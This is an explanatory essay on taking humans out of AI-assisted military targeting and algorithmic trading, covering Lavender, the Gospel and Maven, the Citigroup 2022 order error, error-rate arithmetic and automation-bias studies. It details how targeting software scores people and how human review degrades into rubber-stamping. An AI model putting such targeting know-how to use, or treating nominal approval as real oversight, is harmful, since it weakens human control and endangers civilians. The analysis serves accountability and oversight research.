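# Removing the human from AI-driven targeting and trading decisions

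## What it means to take a person out of a decision

Armed forces and financial firms both use software for decisions that people once made one at a time. In war, programs search images, phone signals and sensor readings for things to attack, and some weapons find and strike a target on their own after someone switches them on. In stock markets, programs decide what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and send the orders to an exchange themselves. This is usually called "taking the human out of the loop", where the loop is the cycle from information to decision to action. Most real decisions have several parts, and a person can be removed from one part and stay in the others, although the phrase suggests that the machine takes over at a single moment.

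### Six steps, in an air strike and in a share order

Most decisions involve six steps. A person or a machine gathers data, proposes an action, approves it and carries it out. There may then be a chance to stop or undo it, and a person has to answer for the result.

When an army plans an air strike on a building it believes to be an ammunition store, analysts gather satellite images, sensor data and phone signals. An analyst or a program uses these to nominate the building as a target. The staff then picks a munition and estimates how many civilians the blast might kill. Some armed forces do this calculation by computer, according to the *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A commander then approves the strike. International humanitarian law, which limits how war may be fought, requires a human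 to judge whether the attack is lawful. The crew can break off the attack until they release the bomb, but nobody can undo it after impact. Afterwards the force assesses the damage, and if the building was in fact a block of flats, investigators ask who was at fault.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reduces several published military doctrines to four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means, executing the mission, and assessing the effect. It warns that in practice these phases often overlap or run in reverse. A decision to use force can begin well before anyone has a specific target in mind.

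A share order passes through the same steps in minutes or less. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London arm set out to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the route such an order took. The data were share prices and the make-up of an index. The trader typed the basket into an order management system, which worked out an order for each share, compared those orders with preset limits, displayed any warnings and prompted the trader to confirm. The trader clicked OK. An algorithm then cut each order into small pieces, and a router sent the pieces to exchanges over the day. The trader could cancel whatever had not yet traded. For shares already sold, the practical remedy is to buy them back at the current market price. If something goes wrong, the bank answers to its regulators.

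In much electronic trading, no person approves individual orders. A program proposes each order, and the only approval comes from a pre-trade control, an automatic check that can block the order before it reaches the market. Here, "clearing" a trade means letting the order through this check. The word also has another meaning in finance. The CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from an international committee of central banks, defines clearing as transmitting, reconciling and sometimes confirming transactions before settlement. A clearing house does this after buyer and seller have traded. It may also act as a central counterparty, which *Clearing Agencies*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes as the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Settlement, the exchange of shares for cash, normally takes place one business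 day after the trade in the United States, according to the SEC's *New "T+1" Settlement Cycle*. A clearing house protects each side against the other's default, but it does not assess whether the order was sensible.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave the three terms their standard form for weapons, though it defined the last slightly more narrowly, as a weapon that needs no human input or interaction. It also counted as "fully autonomous" any weapon whose human supervisor can do so little that the supervision hardly matters. The time available to intervene can therefore change a system's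 class even if its design stays the same.

The American C-RAM gun detects incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds and destroys them with 20-millimeter fire. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target, which would put the operator in the loop. But the writer Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says the operator has only a veto, has about half a second to use it, and rarely wants to contradict the machine. Nobody can examine a radar track in that time, so for most purposes the operator is out of the loop. The stakes are lower than this suggests, because the gun stays in one place and aims at munitions. The remaining danger to bystanders comes largely from falling shrapnel.

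In the market example above, the Citigroup trader typed the value of the basket of shares into the field for the number of units, and the system built a sale of $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The Bank of England counted 65 hard blocks among them, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them without noticing the mistake. A second pop-up showed that about $196 billion of shares remained to be sold, and the trader clicked OK. The trader cancelled the order fourteen minutes after entering it. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across thirteen countries, while a broad index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent.

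The trader had formally approved that sale, but the approval did not work as a check on its size, so the trader was effectively absent from that step. The main problem was a badly designed screen, whereas with the C-RAM it is lack of time. The trader still had some control over the later stage, because the cancellation worked, though late.

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks cases like the C-RAM are a reason to drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), he objects that it sets no minimum standard for what the human does, so someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is as much "in the loop" as someone who weighs the evidence. The answer also depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the decision is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Both objections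 are sound, but they matter less when one asks about each step separately. The C-RAM operator has almost no part in approving a shot, while the people who decide where to put the gun and when to switch it on have a large part in what it does.

### Software that recommends and weapons that select

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or trades, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Israel's Lavender and the American Maven are well-known military examples. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

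The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. It also sets out an approval process for such weapons. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it, so the definition covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons. The department uses "select" to mean identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A missile that homes in by itself on a formation an operator has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous. A missile sent to find and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

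The Red Cross definition has nearly the same core. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines these weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After activation, sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or movement, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a generalized "target profile". The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). Such weapons do not require artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the Red Cross definition, although the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

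Neither text treats targeting software as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC sets decision-support tools aside for separate discussion, and Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. As a result, a function that cues possible targets to an operator falls under the directive when it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but not when it runs on a computer at headquarters.

The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support matters most when the machine is wrong. If an autonomous weapon marks a civilian as a combatant, it will attack that civilian unless something stops it. With decision support, as Blanchard and Bruun put it, the harm is indirect, because a person must first believe the output and then act on it. That extra stage is a safeguard only if the person can question the output. Some systems can fall into either category, depending on their settings. In manual mode,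 the US Patriot missile system leaves the decision to engage with the operator, while in "auto-fire" mode it engages the selected target by itself. In July 2026, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, though Outlook India reports that states agreed on the basic elements of a definition that September.

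### What pushes people out, and what they gain by it

Speed is the oldest reason for taking people out of decisions. Germany's Mantis system can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a projectile about three kilometers away, which leaves no time for discussion. American officials have made the same argument well beyond rocket defense, and DiNapoli quotes two of them. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to act "at the speed of relevance". Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 of keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible anymore." Trading firms were automating decisions earlier. The Chicago Fed (2010) described firms whose programs sent thousands of order messages per second to an exchange with little or no human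 intervention, a business that would be impossible if a person had to approve each message.

The volume of data removes people from decisions even when there is time for them to decide. Modern surveillance yields more material than analysts can read, so software filters it, and analysts see mainly what the filter lets through. They still decide, but from a selection that someone or something else has made.

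Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, and a drone that needs the operator's approval to strike then becomes useless. This gives armies a strong reason to let drones finish an attack alone. Trading has no close equivalent, since exchanges want to receive orders. Letting a drone do this need not mean full autonomy. Ukraine's defense ministry has described interceptor drones that guide themselves after an operator picks the incoming aircraft and gives the order to engage. Outlook India notes that resistance to jamming does not in itself make a weapon autonomous.

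Cost is another reason to take people out of decisions. Weapons that need less supervision need fewer people, and automated trading is cheaper than manual trading. The prospect of savings can also lead organizations to automate before they have thought carefully about the operators. After the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, Navy investigators acknowledged that designers tend to add automation for economic reasons, such as smaller crews, without considering its effect on people trained on older equipment.

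Supporters largely present these same pressures as benefits. They say autonomous weapons offer greater reach and endurance, faster reactions and less risk to one's own soldiers. Decision-support tools are also defended on humanitarian grounds. Even the ICRC, which is cautious about such tools, accepts that careful use could reduce civilian harm, for instance by tracking where civilians are or by helping a commander choose a less destructive munition. It says this depends on how the tools are designed and used, and warns that faster operations also raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

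The case is better documented in markets. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, including liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy and sell. It also cites studies in which some kinds of algorithmic trading may have made periods of stress worse. The benefit is therefore fairly well established in normal conditions but much less certain in periods of stress.

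### Moving upstream

People usually keep some role in these systems, but they set the thresholds and limits for all cases instead of judging each one. Singer says the human role in the C-RAM is mainly in its initial programming. With an autonomous weapon, someone chooses the types of target long before launch, perhaps while the weapon is still being designed. The ICRC wants states to require further limits on where a weapon may operate, how long it stays active and how many engagements it may carry out. The AI agents that now trade for retail customers leave people even less to decide, since the customer gives a general instruction and the agent picks the trades.

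In the Citigroup case, the people who set the trading controls had more influence over what happened on 2 May 2022 than the trader who clicked OK. Automatic limits blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion basket, far more than the trader's own cancellation stopped. But the controls also had gaps. The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although its New York counterpart had had one since May 2013. The hard limit on a single order was $2 billion, which the FCA judged too high to be effective. The bank had also loosened another control during the turbulence at the start of the Covid pandemic and never reviewed it.

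The person who sets a limit upstream has not seen the case it will apply to. A commander who restricts a weapon to one valley for one hour has not looked at the particular truck it hits. It therefore seems a mistake to treat upstream choices as a full replacement for approval. James Baker, whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. That is true, but by that standard every machine, even a landmine, has a human in the loop.

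## How software nominates military targets

The most important early choices in targeting software are what data the program learns from and how high a score makes someone a suspect. Public reporting on Israel's systems in Gaza and on the American Maven Smart System shows where people make these choices, although much of the information about Israel's systems comes from anonymous officers.

Targeting programs tend to follow the same steps. The software takes in data, such as phone records or drone video, and turns them into measurable traits called features, such as how often a person changes phones or the outline of a vehicle. A model combines the features into a score, and people set a threshold. Everything above the threshold goes onto a list, usually with the highest scores at the top. Staff, or more software, then locate each target and match it to a weapon. In the Israeli and American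 systems, a person still formally approves the attack.

### How Lavender scores people

Lavender is an Israeli program that marks people as suspected militants. Most public knowledge of its use in the Gaza war comes from Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The magazine shared these accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage relies on the same officers.

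According to the officers, Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers gave the program information about known members. It identified traits these members shared, then searched the rest of the population for the same traits. A person with several of them gets a high rating and becomes a potential target.

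A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, gives some idea of the traits. It describes a "target machine" much like Lavender, without using the name. The traits it lists include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People choose the first traits, and the machine later finds more by itself. Some of these traits probably identify militants less reliably in wartime, when ordinary families also flee their homes and lose or swap their phones.

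Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation that the unit's head of data science gave in February 2023, and believes the tool described there was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used "positive unlabeled learning", in which developers start with a group of people they already suspect and a much larger group whose status is unconfirmed, and the program searches the second group for people who resemble the first. An analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point instead describes Lavender as supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. The difference affects how well anyone can test the program, because if the data contain no confirmed civilians, developers have to estimate how many civilians it wrongly marks instead of counting them.

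The labels can also be wrong. A source who worked with the data science team told Abraham that the training data for "Hamas operatives" included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Training on their phone habits made the program more likely to pick out other civilians with similar habits.

The Lieber Institute analysis treats the score as the probability that a person belongs to one of the groups. A score of 80 means an 80 percent chance only if about 80 of every 100 people with that score are members. It is unclear whether anyone checked this for Lavender.

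### What the army denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this. In a written reply to the Guardian, it said it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the "system" in the Guardian's questions as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which gives analysts up-to-date information on members of armed groups, and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also said it assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually.

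Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A database that is not a list of approved targets can still supply the names from which officers choose. A directive sets out what analysts must do, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war, when one of them spent about 20 seconds on each name. Elliott reconciles the accounts in a similar way in *Expedient or Reckless?*, arguing that the army correctly describes what the tools are for and the officers describe how people used them under pressure. Elliott also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say the tools serve only a very preliminary stage, after which lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send recommendations back.

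A former military lawyer named Cox commented beneath Elliott's article that it relied too heavily on unnamed sources, who may be biased or may have seen only part of the process. Cox thought it just as reasonable to infer that the army was using technology to comply with the law. The caution about the sources is fair, especially for their claims about how officers used Lavender. The evidence that the army had some kind of scoring tool is stronger. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science center, whom Abraham identifies as "Col. Yoav", described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that people make the final decisions.

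That lecture is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that the army uses software to predict who is a militant. But it does not prove that officers used the same tool in October 2023, or that they used it carelessly. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

### Lowering the threshold

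A score becomes a nomination only when someone sets a threshold. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more. According to B., the system produced 37,000 potential human targets at its peak, but the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the list began to fill with police officers and civil defense staff. The army denies that any such kill list existed.

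An illustration with invented numbers shows why the length of the list and its quality move in opposite directions. Suppose that a territory has 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A program finds 90 percent of the fighters, which is 27,000 people. It also wrongly marks 1 percent of the other 970,000, which is 9,700 people. These are false positives. The list has 36,700 names, and 26 percent of them are wrong, even though the program makes a mistake about only one in a hundred non-fighters. If it wrongly marks 10 percent of the others, most of the list is wrong:

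| | 1% of others wrongly marked | 10% of others wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Others on the list | 9,700 | 97,000 |
| Length of the list | 36,700 | 124,000 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 26% | 78% |

The base rate, the share of fighters in the whole population, is only 3 percent here, so a small error rate applied to everyone else misidentifies many people as fighters.

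Now suppose an officer starts with the shorter list and lowers the threshold, without any new information about the people being scored. The program finds 95 percent of the fighters instead of 90, but also marks 3 percent of the others instead of 1. The list grows by 20,900 names, of which 1,500 are fighters and 19,400, or 93 percent, are not. Most of the fighters were already on the list, and most people in the next band of scores only slightly resemble them.

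The 30,000 in this example matches an Israeli estimate of Hamas's membership, reported in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, but the error rates are made up. The 36,700 is close to Lavender's reported 37,000 only by coincidence, and the 26 percent is not an estimate of Lavender's errors.

### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

The officers' figure for Lavender came from a check about two weeks into the war. According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had marked and found that it had identified about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists.

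Since the sample came from people already on the list, the 90 percent ought to mean that nine out of ten names were correct. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 wrong names. Some other meanings would be less favorable. "90 percent accurate" could mean that the program finds 90 percent of all fighters, which by itself doesn't show how many civilians are on the list. It could also mean that the program classifies 90 percent of the whole population correctly. That would be a very poor result, because in the illustration a program that marked nobody would classify 97 percent of people correctly. For the program in the illustration to find 90 percent of the fighters and have nine in ten names correct, it could wrongly mark only about 3 in every 1,000 people who aren't fighters.

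How the checkers defined a correct result matters more than the sample size. With 300 names, chance alone would usually shift the result by no more than three or four percentage points. Abraham first describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", then reports that 10 percent of the people marked did not belong to its military wing at all, which is a different standard. Hamas also ran ministries and a police force, and someone who works for one of them may be affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target. The army's own statement lists two kinds of lawful target: members of an organized armed group and people who directly take part in hostilities. If the checkers accepted looser ties, the share of lawful targets was below 90 percent. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* similarly puts the error at about 10 percent even by the system's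 own "lax criteria".

The result also holds only for the threshold in use when staff took the sample. If officers later lowered it, as B. said they did, they would have needed a new sample to measure the longer list's accuracy. And the 10 percent covers only people the program wrongly marked, not the relatives and neighbors who died alongside someone it marked correctly.

B., an officer who defended the system, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another defender thought it worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person. B.'s comparison has some merit, since grieving soldiers also make mistakes. But nobody has published an error rate for the older method, in which officers built a case against each person by hand, so the accuracy of the two methods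 can't be compared. The older method was also used for only a few dozen senior figures, so the same error rate would harm far fewer people.

### From a name to a bomb

The Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, nominates buildings and other structures instead of people. Accounts of it rely less on anonymous testimony than accounts of Lavender do. On 2 November 2023 the army's spokesperson said that the system "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news outlet Ynet that the army's target machine had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. He said that in some earlier years the army had found about 50 a year there. The claim that officers then spent little time on each target comes from unnamed sources.

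Outsiders know less about how the Gospel works, but Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same kind of learning as Lavender. Elliott plausibly guesses that if many intelligence reports about one militant mention the same place, the software suggests that place, which in Gaza would often be the family home. According to press reports, the system nominates structures including tunnels, the homes of suspected militants and "power targets". Power targets are high-rises and public buildings, which former and serving intelligence personnel say the army bombs to pressure civilians. The army said that all such strikes had a legitimate military target. By its own count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets. Software can find a tower block with a Hamas office in it, but a person must first decide that one office is enough to nominate the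 whole tower.

An attacker who has a person's name and address still needs to know when the person is there. The officers said that a tracking program called Where's Daddy? alerted them when a marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details. The tool tracks phones, which don't reliably show where their owners are, because cell towers give only an approximate position and people lend or lose their phones. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a militant had given a phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger.

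Errors at this stage add to those in the list. If nine in ten names were correct and, independently, a hypothetical nine in ten phones were with the right person, only 81 percent of alerts would point to an intended target. Deciding who goes on the tracking list also sets a kind of threshold. One officer told Abraham of adding about 1,200 people in a day without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had dropped.

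The last step is the choice of weapon. Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects marked by Lavender, to save expensive guided ones. The army might then leave a suspect in a high-rise alone, because hitting one floor needed a more accurate bomb, but it could kill a suspect in a low building along with everyone inside. Two sources said that officers were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect in the first weeks, and B. said that the limit later fell to five and rose again. The army replied that it chooses a munition for each target according to the building, its surroundings and the likely effect on civilians, and that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that about 45 percent were unguided. Both figures cover all strikes, so they don't show which bombs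 the army used on junior suspects.

Some software both develops targets and works out which weapons could hit them. Mimran and Dahan describe an Israeli tool of this kind called Fire Factory. Elliott considers this combination dangerous, because intelligence staff who find targets should be separate from the operations staff who attack them, so that the people who carry out attacks don't influence who counts as a target. Cox disagrees, arguing that armies deliberately put both groups in the same cell and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. Either arrangement can work if someone has the job of saying no, but a combined tool does not by itself ensure that anyone does.

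### What Maven does, and where Claude fits

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts deal with more drone video than they could watch. Its computer-vision models detect and identify objects in images and video, according to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over the computer-vision work in 2023. Military staff see the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, on their screens. This software combines the detections with radar, intercepted signals, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces.

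*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reconstructs how the system works from public demonstrations, interviews and company documents. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When a model detects a possible target in live video, a yellow box appears around it. A user selects the target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, comparing their time needed, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch its effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this had previously taken eight or nine separate systems.

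Finding a vehicle in a picture is easier than identifying members of an armed group, which is Lavender's task. An analyst can look at the picture again to check whether the vehicle is a tank, but no picture shows whether a man is a member. Maven also uses databases, though, and these can be out of date. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), the system cross-references military records with open sources to find potential targets, both before and during a war. A model can recognize a building correctly while the record of its use is years out of date, as it apparently was for the girls' school that an American missile hit in Minab, Iran.

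The gains in speed are large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that one unit had cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes in an exercise, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Whitworth also described units making 1,000 good decisions as a goal of Army leaders, but Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) presents 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as something Maven can already do.

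American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. CSIS puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven. These strike counts do not show how many targets the software found or how many were correct. Intelligence staff build databases of thousands of possible targets well in advance, so much of the first day's list may have been years old.

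The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is less clear. Palantir connected it to classified networks after a partnership announced in November 2024. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, cites three unnamed people who describe Maven as providing real-time targeting and prioritization in Iran, with Claude embedded in it. Air Force Times also reports that Maven uses Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft legal justifications for strikes. Defense One argues instead that Claude is an add-on that helps other parts of Maven work together and does not recommend targets. Its main evidence is that Maven's core functions are older than any large language model.

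That evidence shows that Maven could nominate targets without Claude, but not what Claude did in 2026. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS says that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Klare similarly says that the combined system lists targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them. A model that only sorts what other models have found can still determine which 50 of 5,000 candidates an officer reads first. Based on the public evidence, Claude probably did more to influence the order of targets than to find new ones. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of its use.

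### How well Maven recognizes what it sees

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, the data showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure object recognition, so they cannot be compared with Lavender's 90 percent. They also don't separate missed targets from false identifications. An attacker who misses a real missile launcher loses an opportunity, whereas marking a farm truck as a launcher may kill the driver.

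Location seems to explain much of the variation in accuracy, so a model's results in one war are a poor guide to its results in another. The first Maven algorithm went to the Middle East in late 2017 and, a week into combat trials, recognized people, vehicles and types of building about 80 percent of the time, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

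Users also cannot rely on the software's confidence scores to show when it is likely to be wrong. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting program, separate from Maven, that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. If an officer accepted only targets rated at, say, 80 percent confidence or higher, most of the targets such a program passed would be wrong, and raising the threshold slightly would not help.

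All these measurements are old by the standards of computer vision. MeriTalk reports that NGA has since created formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from Maven, and CSIS writes that the wider system has improved dramatically. The 60 percent figure is best treated as historical, but no newer official recognition score seems to be public to replace it.

Combat results could fill the gap if armed forces kept track of them. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars and The Independent asked whether software had played a part. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this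 strike was one of those the technology officer had described. A military needs to know which strikes began with a software nomination to work out how often those nominations were wrong.

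## Why a person's approval may check nothing

Once software has nominated a target, a person usually has to approve it before anyone attacks. The approval removes an error only if that person recognizes a wrong nomination and refuses it. Suppose that a share *e* of the proposals is wrong, and that the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The share of all proposals that are wrong and still get through is then

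*e* × (1 − *c*)

If 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, 50 wrong targets get through, or 5 percent of all nominations. If the reviewer catches none, all 100 get through. The strikes are then the same as they would be without a reviewer, except that a person has signed off on each one.

The catch rate *c* falls when the reviewer is in a hurry or trusts the machine too much. Less obviously, it also falls when the reviewer sees only the machine's own data. If a program wrongly marks a man because he changes phones often, and the officer's screen shows only his phone records, the officer will find the same grounds for suspicion that the program found. To catch the mistake, the officer needs other evidence, such as a report that the man drives an ambulance. A second reviewer also helps only if that reviewer has other evidence. If two reviewers each catch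 half of the errors, independently of each other, a quarter of the errors get through. If both read the same screen and miss the same errors, half still get through.

A reviewer also cannot judge options the software does not show. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out competing hypotheses and shows a commander one "best" target, with nothing to compare it with. The formula counts only errors among the proposals, so it excludes this kind of failure.

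### What a careful review costs

The time needed to review 1,000 targets a day depends almost entirely on how long each one takes:

| Time per target | Person-hours per day | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 250 | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |

One officer can review the whole list within a shift by spending 20 seconds on each target. If each review took two hours, a force that had cut its targeting cell to about 20 people, as American units did in exercises with Maven, would need eight times that many for the review alone.

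According to a later War on the Rocks article, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the pace widely cited for the American war against Iran, leave about 86 seconds per decision. That figure holds if one person makes all the decisions, one after another. A hundred reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have almost two and a half hours for each target. For stationary targets, the number of trained staff therefore limits how long each review can take. But a moving launcher may be gone before a two-hour review ends.

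Elliott did a similar calculation for the first days of the Gaza war, when the Israeli air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in 100 hours, or 36 an hour. From Mimran's figure of at most about 50 military lawyers for the campaign, Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target. Elliott finds careful legal review at that pace implausible, even though some targets, such as regular rocket launch sites, were probably already on file.

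Cox, the former military lawyer who disputed Elliott's article, replied that the law does not require a lawyer to look at every file, and that well-trained commanders can apply the rules themselves. Cox also gave some of the better evidence that review can work. In thousands of reviews, Cox often found problems that a non-specialist would have missed, and several times raising them prevented a strike that would have killed or injured civilians. But Cox did these reviews late in the war in Afghanistan, at a much slower pace than in Gaza.

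### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, even though they knew that the AI targeting system, Lavender, was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Many of them checked only that the person was a man.

Checking that a target is male catches only one kind of mistake. A woman on a list of suspected fighters is almost certainly there in error, but a wrongly listed male teacher, policeman or cousin of a militant would pass. If one in 20 of the wrongly marked people were women (an invented figure), the check would catch 5 percent of the errors and reduce the wrong share of the list from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent.

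The army replied that its analysts must examine each target independently, but Elliott points out that it did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

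The officers' account is still a credible description of what some of them did in the first weeks, but nobody outside the army knows how common this was. Kahn and colleagues' explanation would also give the problem a different cause without solving it. If commanders had knowingly accepted a list with one wrong name in ten, an officer who approved it in 20 seconds was carrying out a policy, and training that officer to be more skeptical of software would have changed little.

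### Experiments with aircraft and strikes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice that is more reliable than their own judgment.

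Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft. They had 10 seconds for each, or 7 in the harder rounds, and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

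They did so 23 percent of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

These rates measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

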